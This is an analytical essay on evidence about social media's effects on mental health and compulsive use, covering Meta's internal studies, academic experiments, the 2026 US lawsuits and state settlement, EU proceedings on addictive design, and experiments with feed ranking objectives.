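In *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use for 12 weeks. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group about $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still spent 19 fewer minutes a day on these apps than the control group, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit.

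Another randomly chosen group could set daily limits on its own future use. Its members were not paid to set limits, and a person with perfect self-control would have no reason to, but the group cut its use by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%. Participants also tended to underestimate how much they would use their phones in the following weeks. In the two-selves model, this means the reflective self did not fully allow for the impulsive one.

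From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This estimate depends on the assumptions of an economic model fitted to the experiment, whereas the 16% reduction was measured directly. Both figures describe adults who volunteered for a study of phone use. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), reports that social media and smartphones rank among the top activities for which people feel they lack self-control.

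If 31% is roughly right, people would still choose most of their use on reflection. But that figure is an average, and people differ widely. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported on an internal Facebook survey, which suggested that about one in eight users felt their use was compulsive enough to affect their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. The company objected that "problematic use" is not addiction.

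### Users who want everyone to leave

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied whether people use TikTok and Instagram partly because it is unpleasant to be the only one who doesn't. They asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They then asked how the students valued deactivating their own account along with those of most other students at their university. The researchers promised to act on some of the answers, which gave participants a reason to be honest.

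In their 2023 working paper, Bursztyn and colleagues report that users would have to be paid an average of $59 to leave TikTok by themselves and $47 to leave Instagram by themselves. By the usual standard in economics, this makes both products valuable. But the same users would on average have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. By this measure, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would have been better off if the product did not exist.

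In the two-selves model, this corresponds to a fall in W, the value of doing something else. Suppose time away from the app was worth 1.2 per item before the user's friends joined and 1 afterwards. A user who views 14 items gains 1 point by opening the app. But the same time would have been worth 2.8 points more (14 × 0.2) before the app arrived, so the user is 1.8 points worse off overall. This could happen even to someone with perfect self-control.

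The dollar amounts are less certain than the direction of the result. The students had to imagine their whole university leaving Instagram for a month, which few had experienced. They were also older than the teenagers at the centre of the debate. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the ranked feed, because students who stayed off Instagram would also miss social events if everyone else on campus used a chronological version.

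### What Instagram asked teenage girls

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal quoted an internal Instagram slide from 2019: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." This became the most famous finding in the Haugen leak, but the slide's wording is misleading about what Instagram's researchers had measured.

The slide came from a survey of 22,410 users in six countries, according to Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms*. The researchers asked whether respondents had experienced certain problems anywhere in the past 30 days. They then asked some of those who reported a problem whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact. The "one in three" were therefore a third of the girls who reported a body image problem, not of all girls. Facebook's head of research published more of the results in Raychoudhury (2021), *What Our Research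 Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*. The table shows her figures, except that in the rows for body image and for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Problem reported by teenage girls | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
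| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

On 11 of the 12 problems on the slide, more girls said Instagram had helped than said it had made things worse. Body image was the exception, though about two thirds of girls reported no impact or a benefit there.

The numbers are also imprecise. Facebook disclosed in *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, its annotated copy of the slides, that fewer than 150 teenage girls had answered the questions about body image. With 150 answers, the 32.5% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 7.5 percentage points from chance alone. The respondents were also not a random sample of users. Facebook commented that the survey recorded perceptions and could not show what Instagram had caused, and it called its own staff's causal wording "myopic".

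These are sound objections, but they apply equally to the results that Facebook liked. A girl who believes that Instagram eased her loneliness cannot know how lonely she would have been without it, just as a girl who blames it for her dislike of her body cannot know how she would have felt otherwise. Raychoudhury nevertheless wrote that Instagram "helps many teens who are struggling" on the basis of the same answers. The survey cannot establish whether Instagram helped or harmed teenagers, but it gave the company's staff reason in 2019 to investigate body image in particular.

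A second set of slides from 2019 reported on focus groups of 40 teenagers and a survey of about 2,600 in the United States and Britain. The slides were the source of the widely repeated figures that 6% of American and 13% of British teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. Facebook explained that the calculation left out everyone who reported problems but said none had started on the app. Sixteen respondents, about 0.6% of the whole sample, said they had had suicidal thoughts that started on Instagram. The claim that teenagers blame Instagram for anxiety and depression "unprompted" came from the focus groups, for which the company had recruited teenagers who were already struggling. But the discussion guide included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse.

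In the same survey, teenagers who were dissatisfied with their lives were more likely to say that Instagram made them feel worse. They may be more vulnerable to the app, or they may judge everything more negatively. About a third of the teenagers wanted help controlling how much time they spent on Instagram.

The March 2020 slides on body image give more detail about how the app might do harm. They report that 66% of teenage girls and 40% of boys experienced negative social comparison on Instagram, meaning they felt worse after comparing themselves with others. *Research on Instagram and Teens*, a summary by the campaign group Fairplay, lists the causes the researchers identified. Users post only their best moments, celebrities make ordinary people's looks seem inadequate, and users spiral between the feed, other people's profiles and Explore, the page where Instagram recommends posts by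 strangers. The researchers thought TikTok's emphasis on jokes and dancing gave its users some protection. Raychoudhury did not dispute the 40% for boys, but replied that 50% of American boys in a survey said Instagram made them feel better about themselves.

### The survey of bad experiences

In 2021 Instagram asked about 238,000 users what had happened to them on the app in the past seven days. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant, helped develop the survey. According to The Wall Street Journal (2023), 13% of users under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances. More than a fifth had felt worse about themselves after seeing other people's posts, and 26% had seen hostility towards someone because of their race, religion or identity.

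This survey was much larger than the one from 2019, and its questions covered recent events rather than teenagers' judgments of what Instagram had caused. A 14-year-old can more reliably report whether a stranger propositioned her than whether an app made her depressed. Meta replied that surveys of users' perceptions and its own counts of rule-breaking posts measure different things, and that it acts on both. That is true, but it does not weaken the finding, because a message can frighten a child without breaking a rule.

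The results are less useful as evidence about ranking, because sexual advances mostly reach teenagers through private messages and comments, which don't need a feed to promote them. A recommender system could contribute by suggesting teenagers' accounts to adults who make sexual advances, but the survey did not trace how they had come into contact.

### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta also ran its own experiment with the survey firm Nielsen, code-named Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. According to internal documents quoted in a lawsuit by American school districts, participants "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison". The districts allege that Meta then cancelled further work and declared the findings tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company (Reuters, in Insurance Journal, 2025). One employee disagreed,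 writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison" (Firstpost). Another compared staying silent about the results to tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had stopped the study because it was flawed. According to LegalReader, he described it as a pilot that tried and failed to overcome "expectation effects", which Fast Company explains as the influence of people's beliefs on their results. Participants know they have quit Facebook, so those who expect to feel better may report feeling better for that reason alone. Stone said the study had found only that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them felt better after quitting.

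Expectation effects are a problem for every deactivation experiment, including those by independent academics. But some people may believe that Facebook is bad for them because they have noticed that it is. Those people would then also be the ones who benefited from leaving, which would explain the pattern Stone describes. He went too far when he said that such a result shows nothing about the actual effect of using the platform.

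The public accounts do not give the size of the improvement or its margin of error, so Mercury adds little to what outside researchers have found about mood. It is better evidence of how Meta handled its findings. Meta's own experiment gave it evidence that its product might make users unhappy, but the company did not publish that evidence or complete the research that could have corrected the pilot's flaw. Stone may be right that the pilot was poor, but the obvious next step was then to run a better study.

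### Leaving the platforms in 2020

The deactivation experiment before the 2020 election also measured mood. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, combined answers about happiness, depression and anxiety into an index. People who stayed off Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the control group, and those who stayed off Instagram scored 0.041 better. The 2018 experiment also found that leaving Facebook made people slightly happier.

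An improvement of 0.060 SD in emotional well-being would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Facebook mainly helped people over 35, and leaving Instagram mainly helped women under 25. The Instagram result fits the concern about young women, but the researchers labelled this part of the analysis exploratory. When researchers compare several age groups of men and women on two platforms, at least one will often stand out by chance. All the participants were adults.

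Like the political results, these small effects come from one person leaving while their friends stay. The benefit might be larger if a whole school left together.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened to one group of colleges after another from 2004, which allowed Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin to compare whole student bodies. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), they combined the dates on which colleges gained access with a national survey of students' health. In simplified form, they estimated:

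effect = (change in mental health at colleges that had just gained access) − (change over the same period at colleges that had not)

The subtraction removes national trends and lasting differences between colleges. The estimate would be wrong only if something else had worsened students' mental health at each group of colleges just as Facebook arrived there. Access to Facebook worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which Braghieri and his co-authors equate with about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The study avoids the problem of friends who stay behind because its measure includes students who never joined. It also avoids the expectation problem because people answering a general health survey had no reason to think about Facebook.

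The researchers concluded that unfavorable social comparison was the likely cause. The effect was larger among students more likely to compare themselves unfavorably with others, such as those who lived off campus. Students also came to believe their peers drank more, although their own drinking did not change. This suggests Facebook distorted their view of other people's lives.

Facebook had already spread to these colleges when it introduced News Feed in September 2006. The students in the study were mostly looking at one another's profiles on a computer, with no ranked feed or phone notifications. So the best natural experiment on social media and mental health mainly measured harm from a product without an engagement-ranked feed. It strongly supports the claim that social media can make young people unhappier, but provides almost no support for the claim that ranking is the reason. A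 modern feed might make social comparison worse by selecting the most admired photographs, or it might dilute comparison with videos by strangers.

### The dispute over teenage depression

In a US government survey, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to about 29% in 2021. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt attributed much of this rise to smartphones and social media. The psychologist Candice Odgers, who reviewed the book for *Nature*, objected that researchers had spent years looking for effects as large as Haidt's account requires and had found small, mixed or no associations. She argued that where an association exists, it may arise because unhappy teenagers use social media more.

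Much of the argument is about how to describe the same weak correlations. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Jean Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same surveys, looking only at girls and social media instead of averaging in boys and television, and found correlations between about 0.1 and 0.25.

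Even a correlation of 0.2 explains only 4% of the variation, but it could matter a good deal. Suppose that 15% of girls who use social media lightly (one standard deviation below average) are depressed, and that depression rises in proportion to use. About 26% of heavy users (one standard deviation above average) would then be depressed if the correlation is 0.2, and about 18% if it is 0.06. Whether a parent should worry depends on which correlation is right and how much of it is due to social media. The surveys cannot establish the cause, because they cannot rule out Odgers's explanation.

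Experiments can test whether social media affects mental health, but researchers disagree about how to combine their results. Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect near zero that was not statistically significant. In a 2025 commentary listed by the Tech and Society Lab at NYU, Zach Rausch and Haidt replied that his analysis should not inform this debate. They argue that he mixed breaks of a day or so, when habitual users may feel worse at first, with breaks of several weeks, when mood tends to improve. The distinction makes sense if social media is habit-forming, as the phone experiment suggests. But with so few studies, dividing them after seeing the results can make chance differences look like a pattern. Most of the experiments also tested university students or older adults rather than teenagers.

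Przybylski and Vuorre (2023) examined 72 countries and found no sign that well-being fell as Facebook spread. This is hard to reconcile with large harm to whole populations. But the study had no separate figures for teenage girls, and Facebook was not their main platform by the end of the study period.

After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*, a 2026 article from Haidt's group, addresses the narrower question of whether social media is a safe product for adolescents. It summarizes a review for the *World Happiness Report 2026* that treats the question as a mock civil case with seven lines of evidence. Three concern direct harm to adolescents, and the other four cover whether social media raises the risk of anxiety and depression and whether cutting back helps. The group has also catalogued 31 of Meta's internal studies on a website.

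Seven lines of evidence are less persuasive than they sound if several share a weakness. For instance, whistleblowers and lawyers selected the internal studies, many of which record what teenagers believe about Instagram, as the 2019 slides did. But it is reasonable to ask whether Instagram is safe rather than whether it caused a national trend, because a product can be unsafe without causing one. If an app made 2% of girls worse off by a full standard deviation and left the rest unaffected, the average would fall by only 0.02 SD. Most studies could not detect that change, yet regulators would not accept a toy that seriously injured the same share of children.

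Haidt and his critics also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Odgers and Przybylski want good evidence of harm before governments restrict something that many teenagers value, partly because a mistaken explanation could distract from other causes of depression. Haidt thinks companies should have to show that their products are safe for children. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. More than a hundred experts took part in a survey for a 2025 consensus statement co-written by Haidt. They largely agreed that heavy use can disturb sleep, but considered the evidence for remedies such as age limits preliminary.

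The evidence suggests that, on average, social media slightly worsens adults' mood and that Facebook did slight harm to college students in its early years. Social media has likely done serious harm to some teenagers, given what they report about sexual advances and body image. Nobody has shown that social media explains most of the rise in depression. Better screening and a greater willingness to report symptoms probably account for some of the rise, though hospital admissions for self-harm also rose among girls.

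Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, so classmates should lose access together. Researchers can compare teenagers just below the age limit with those just above it, but they will learn little about whether the apps are harmful if many of the younger group get around the ban.

### Separating the ranking from the rest of the product

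Most of this evidence concerns social media as a whole, but the precedent for AI depends on the recommender system. Instagram kept a chronological feed until 2016, and teenage depression had already been rising for several years by then, so Instagram's ranking algorithm cannot have started the rise that Haidt describes. The timing does not rule out ranking in general as a cause, because Facebook's feed was ranked earlier.

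Ranking increases use. In the 2020 election experiments, a chronological feed cut the time people spent on Facebook by about a fifth and on Instagram by about a tenth. Spending less time there doesn't necessarily mean they were happier. In the two-selves model, a ranked feed can hold people longer because they like it more, and in the experiment on X, switching the ranking on or off had no significant effect on life satisfaction.

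The closest evidence on ranking and vulnerable teenagers comes from another internal Meta study, which Reuters reported in October 2025. Researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and examined what Instagram had shown them over three months. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app, 10.5% of the posts they saw focused on bodies, judged body types or related to disordered eating, compared with 3.3% for the others. The researchers said they could not establish cause and effect. A girl who dislikes her body may look for such posts, and a system that predicts engagement will then supply more. But if on reflection she would rather not see them, the system would still be responding to her impulses. Meta said the study showed its commitment to understanding young people's experiences.

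Other features can help or harm users however the feed is ranked. Nicholas Fitz and colleagues (2019) studied notifications, which bring people back to the app, with 237 smartphone users over two weeks. People who received notifications in three daily batches were in a better mood and felt more in control. People who received none gained few of these benefits and became more anxious about missing something. Infinite scroll and autoplay remove natural stopping points, which in the two-selves model strengthens the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the effect of such features depends on the posts, just as automatic refills of chips do more harm than automatic refills of salad.

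Instagram also tried to reduce social comparison by hiding the number of likes on posts. According to an internal slide from 2020, this did not change overall measures of well-being. The result suggests that visible like counts matter less than critics assumed, though users still compared themselves with the photographs they saw.

A test of ranking could avoid the weakness that Stone found in Project Mercury, because people rarely notice a change in the order of posts, whereas they always know when they have left a platform. Meta could ask teenagers and their parents to consent to an unspecified change, show a random half of the teenagers fewer posts about bodies and appearance, and survey all the teenagers about their mood over the following year. Both groups would have the same expectations and their friends would still be on the app, so any difference would come from the ranking. Meta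 constantly runs such experiments to measure engagement, but it has not published one that measures teenagers' mental health.

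## The 2026 lawsuits and settlements

In 2026, American juries began deciding whether social media had injured young people. By May, more than 3,300 addiction lawsuits were pending in California state court and another 2,400 in federal court there, according to Khaleej Times' *YouTube, Snap, and TikTok settle school district's social media addiction claims* (2026). The plaintiffs include teenagers, school districts, local governments and states.

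### Suing over the design

Section 230 shields platforms from liability for their users' posts, and the Rohingya refugees lost their appeal because of it. A girl who sued Instagram over photographs that made her dislike her body would face the same obstacle. The plaintiffs' lawyers therefore argued that the companies had designed a harmful product. They said that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and algorithmic recommendations cause compulsive use, and that the companies are responsible for these features because they built them.

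Judge Carolyn Kuhl's ruling in November 2025 was the companies' last chance to avoid a trial in Los Angeles. They argued that the plaintiffs had too little evidence that each platform's design had directly caused their depression, insomnia or eating disorders. Kuhl dropped one negligence allegation from one case and sent the other claims to juries, as Mekelburg and Spoto reported in *Meta, ByteDance, Google, Snap to face trial over youth addiction claims*. Sending a claim to a jury means only that a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff.

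### The first two verdicts

The first plaintiff was a 20-year-old Californian woman, known in court as K.G.M., who had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood. She said that the apps' designs had addicted her and caused anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial, which left Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, as defendants.

On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found both companies negligent and found that their negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her. The Tech Portal reports that it awarded her $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta ($2.1 million) and 30% to Google ($0.9 million). The jury also found malice, which allowed it to add punitive damages that brought the total to $6 million.

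In California, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than trivial, but it need not be the main cause. Malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety, so the jury did not have to believe that anyone at Meta wanted to hurt K.G.M. But the law requires stronger evidence for malice than for negligence, so the finding of malice supports the divergence claim more directly than the finding of negligence does.

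Google spokesman José Castaneda had said before the trial that the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which he called a streaming service that people watch mainly on television screens. Meta had said that the evidence would show its long commitment to supporting young people. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

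The verdict can't show how often these products harm people, because it concerns one person and lawyers do not choose test cases at random. The 70/30 split of legal responsibility for K.G.M.'s injuries does not measure how harmful Instagram is compared with YouTube. The case covered infinite scroll and recommendations together, so the result does not show whether the same app with a chronological feed would also have harmed her.

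A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state's case was partly about mental health, but it also accused Meta of concealing what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms. The jury found thousands of violations, each of which added to the penalty. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harm to young people. According to Boston 25 News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*, he also imposed a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, warnings on the platforms and restrictions on AI chatbots. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict. (A further $25 billion penalty in New Mexico, in October, did not turn on addictive design.)

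The New Mexico verdict is weaker evidence about feeds than the K.G.M. verdict. A company can mislead parents about predators however it orders posts, and the penalty depended on the number of violations, not on any estimate of the harm ranking caused.

### Can design be separated from content?

Critics of both verdicts object that the design theory makes Section 230 meaningless. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but only videos of paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it. He concludes that these features do harm only through the content they deliver, and that Section 230 protects companies from liability for that content.

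The thought experiment shows that the harm requires content, but design could still contribute to it. Suppose instead that Instagram kept all its current posts but stopped after twenty and asked whether the user wanted to go on. If a teenager then went to sleep instead of scrolling until two in the morning, the current design would be one cause of the lost sleep. Courts routinely hold people responsible for an injury even when it also had another cause.

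Law professor Eric Goldman, quoted in Techdirt, makes an objection that does not depend on causation. He argues that a social media service consists of other people's posts, and that the company's choices about how to present them are a publisher's editorial decisions. He therefore considers the line between design and publication "illusory".

Goldman's objection is stronger for some features than for others. A company can stop sending notifications at night without changing which posts anybody sees. A recommender system is harder to separate from content, because its output is a selection of posts. If a girl claims that Instagram harmed her by showing her too many pictures of thin women, she is complaining about the pictures as well as the software. The Ninth Circuit treated matching users with content as publishing when it ruled against the Rohingya refugees, but Kuhl let K.G.M.'s case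 proceed on the ground that it concerned "product design and other non-speech issues". Higher courts may have to choose between these approaches. Section 230 is more likely to protect the recommender than any other feature, and the recommender is also the feature that matters most to the precedent for AI.

The plaintiffs' lawyers answer that companies must be accountable for "the design choices they make", and that juries should decide whether those choices caused harm. This answers the paint-drying argument well but doesn't settle where Goldman's line should fall. Masnick also worries about small websites, because every forum has to order its posts. If that order counts as a product design, a volunteer-run forum could face a lawsuit that only a company like Meta can afford to defend.

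### The settlement with the states

In October 2023, dozens of states jointly sued Meta in federal court, alleging that it had made deceptive statements about the risks of its platforms, used features that "induce compulsive use" in minors, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, reports that the four states whose claims went to trial first were seeking roughly $200 billion. The trial began on 18 August 2026. The parties settled in its second week, a day after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified and before Mark Zuckerberg could be called.

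News reports value the settlement at anywhere from $12.7 billion to more than $18 billion, because they count different things. The breakdown in Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026) explains most of the differences:

| Reported value | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $12.7 billion | The money Meta has to pay whatever its rivals do, over ten years |
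| $16.7 billion (rounded to $17 billion in some reports) | The most that 47 states, Washington, D.C., and three territories can receive |
| $17.7 billion | The same, plus $1 billion for Texas, which announced its own deal |
| About $18 billion | The guaranteed $12.7 billion plus a conditional $5.3 billion |

Meta also agreed to pay $459 million over the older Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal and $75 million in legal costs. These payments bring the $17.7 billion to $18.2 billion, slightly more than the sum in the last row, so the reports probably differ on whether the total includes them. Florida and New Mexico are the only states outside the deal.

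According to News From The States, Meta owes the $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube each pay the states about the same amount and agree to one-hour daily limits for young users, night-time restrictions and age checks.

The settlement also requires Meta to change Instagram and Facebook for users under 18. The main changes, as described by Calvert and in the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026), are:

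- a limit of two hours a day across the two apps combined, which only a parent can raise
- a compulsory pause after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes
- no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent changes the setting
- no push notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days
- hidden counts of likes and reactions
- no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- better methods for detecting children under 13 and teenagers who claim to be adults
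- the option of a chronological feed that is not personalized

Only the last of these terms affects ranking, and users keep the ranked feed unless they choose the alternative. Perhaps few will, since about three quarters of the participants in the 2023 experiment on X had stayed with the ranked default. None of the reported terms changes what Meta's recommender system maximizes.

Among the other changes, silencing notifications for part of the day has some support from the earlier experiment with batched notifications, but hiding like counts showed no overall effect on well-being in Instagram's own test.

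The two-hour daily limit could affect Meta's incentives without changing the ranking formula. If a teenager would spend two hours a day on Instagram anyway, Meta can no longer get more of her time by making the feed more compelling. Its incentive is unchanged for a teenager who spends 40 minutes a day there. The limit lasts five years, but it becomes 60 minutes per app for ten years if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable terms. That would halve the time available to a teenager who uses only Instagram, but wouldn't affect one who splits two hours equally between Instagram and Facebook.

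Calvert calls the settlement "a 10-year experiment", but it currently has no control group. Florida might become one if Meta applies the new limits only where it has agreed to them. Researchers could then compare teenagers' sleep and mood in Florida and neighbouring states, before and after the limits take effect. Such a study would measure the effect of the whole package, so it would reveal little about the effect of ranking alone.

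JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) points out that a court can enforce these terms, which makes them harder to abandon than company policy. But Meta conceded nothing, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The size of the payment doesn't measure harm either. A company facing claims of $200 billion might reasonably pay $12.7 billion even if it thought it was unlikely to lose, because a 7% chance of losing the full amount is an expected loss of $14 billion.

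### Cases that ended without a verdict

The companies have avoided a second verdict in the Los Angeles test cases. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with the next plaintiff, R.K.C., who then withdrew the remaining claims against Meta. Two more teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., had a joint trial scheduled for November, and TikTok and YouTube settled with both. Meta settled with S.J. shortly before jury selection and with K.D.B. on 30 October. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports that Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements.

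The terms of Meta's settlement with K.D.B. are confidential. People close to the company told the news agency AFP that it had settled for business reasons. Meta's spokesperson called settlements a normal part of testing such cases and said the company stood by its record, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*.

These outcomes are weak evidence about whether the apps harmed the plaintiffs. A company may settle because it expects to lose, because a trial is expensive, or because it doesn't want its chief executive to testify. The cases that reach a verdict are therefore unrepresentative. Settlements also keep documents out of the public record. The campaign group EPIC notes that the states relied heavily on internal research and messages that Meta had been forced to hand over. Presenting the surveys and pilots in such files to a jury doesn't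 make them better studies.

### Europe's proceedings on addictive design

The European Union regulates addictive design through its Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to mental health. The European Commission, which enforces this requirement, can therefore find a company in breach without proving that it injured a particular person.

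In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaks the law. It concluded that infinite scroll and autoplay put users into "autopilot mode", and that TikTok's screen-time tools are too easy to dismiss. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that the Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The same month, the Commission opened proceedings against the shopping site Shein, partly over the points Shein awards users for activity.

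The Commission reached similar preliminary findings against Meta in July. *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the Commission suggested Instagram and Facebook turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make their recommender systems "less focused on engagement". This proposal goes further than the American settlement because it addresses the recommender systems' objective. Meta replied that the Commission had overlooked its Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and limit use to 15 minutes a day. But Duffy (2026), in *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds*, cites a report by researchers at New York University and Northeastern University that found 66% of Instagram's youth safety tools either did not work or were too hard for a young person to find.

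Both companies can contest the findings, and the Commission does not appear to have issued a final decision against either. If it confirms its view of Meta, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion. That is nearly as much as Meta has guaranteed the American states over a decade.

The European approach avoids Goldman's problem because it doesn't require anyone to separate the design from the posts. But "addictive design" still has no precise definition. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, proposes defining it as a configuration of the whole service, in which features, user data and algorithms work together to keep people there as long as possible. That describes engagement ranking well, but it could also describe a service that people use for hours because they enjoy it. Also, a finding that Meta assessed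 a risk badly would not prove that the harm occurred.

### Does liability make the operator pay?

Liability can correct a market distortion by making a company pay for harm it had left to others. In simplified form, a company that cares only about profit will keep a harmful feature if

extra profit > number of people injured × share of them who win in court × average award

In an example with invented numbers, a feature earns $50 million and injures 1,000 teenagers, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The total harm is $100 million, twice what the feature earns. If 1% of the teenagers win $6 million each, the company pays $60 million and would do better to remove the feature. If only 0.5% win, it pays $30 million and still profits from keeping it. Awards can also be too high. If the feature injured only 100 teenagers, the harm would be $10 million, less than the feature earns, but ten awards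 of $6 million would still give the company a financial reason to remove it.

One award of $6 million makes no difference to Meta, which has annual revenue of $201 billion. If all 3,300 cases in California state court ended the same way, the total would be $19.8 billion, enough to matter even to Meta. The threat of many more verdicts could therefore lead the companies to change their designs, even though the verdict for K.G.M. alone would not.

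The settlement with the states, by contrast, sets fixed payments. The guaranteed money averages $1.27 billion a year, about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payouts "peanuts". Their size may matter less than the fact that they punish only past conduct. Meta will owe the same amount even if it makes its feed more compulsive next year, so the incentive to change has to come from the time limits and the possibility of further lawsuits.

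Competition also weakens that incentive. When it announced the settlement, Meta (2026) wrote that the protections "will only be truly effective" if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. Meta benefits if its rivals accept the same restrictions, and Calvert reports that some critics call the deal "regulatory capture via litigation". But Meta is probably right that a teenager locked out of Instagram will often open TikTok instead. This is some evidence for the full-stack argument's claim that market pressure can stop even a willing company from serving its users better.

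Of all the claims, those from school districts come closest to describing what economists call an externality, because schools pay for counsellors even though they have no part in the exchange between Instagram and their pupils. The Breathitt County district in Kentucky, whose case was the first of about 1,200, sought more than $60 million for these costs and a 15-year mental health program. All the companies settled with the district before trial, so no jury has decided whether schools can recover this money.

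Liability works worst for harms spread across a whole society. If a feed makes a country's politics slightly nastier, it harms millions of people, but each too little to prove an injury worth suing over. Lawsuits also give companies a reason to stop studying the harm they may cause, since both the states and K.G.M. used evidence of what the companies knew. Courts or legislators could reduce this problem by requiring platforms to run such studies and publish the results.

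## What happened when the ranking objective was changed

Companies and researchers have often changed what a feed optimizes, and the results help separate two explanations of harm. If a company adopts a ranking that is better for users or society and then keeps more users or earns more money in the long run, its old objective was a faulty proxy that hurt the company as well as everyone else. If it loses users or money, the harm came from the operator's own interest, and a more accurate measure of value won't persuade it to change. Only a lasting loss of this kind clearly supports the divergence claim.

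Companies usually judge such changes by retention, or whether people keep coming back. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, writes that executives would give up a substantial amount of engagement for better retention, and that teams pursue engagement mainly because it is easier to measure. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at UC Berkeley, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. That is reasonable, though people with a self-control problem also come back.

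### Posts that users called bad for the world

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that posts with a large reach were more likely to be rated bad for the world. Facebook's engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would rate this way, and demoted those posts.

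In early tests, users saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, the results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", or visits. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds, but visits and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

This is good evidence of divergence. Both versions were based on the same survey, so a poor measure of value can't explain why Facebook chose the one that did less for users by that measure but didn't reduce visits. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never changes News Feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent. That is compatible with the summary, in which the drop in visits was the only stated reason to try something else.

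However, the article by Roose and colleagues, who saw a summary of the tests, doesn't give the size of the drop in visits or the length of the tests. Giving up a large improvement to avoid losing 0.01% of visits would show a much stronger preference for growth than giving it up to avoid losing 2%. Visits might also have recovered if Facebook had waited.

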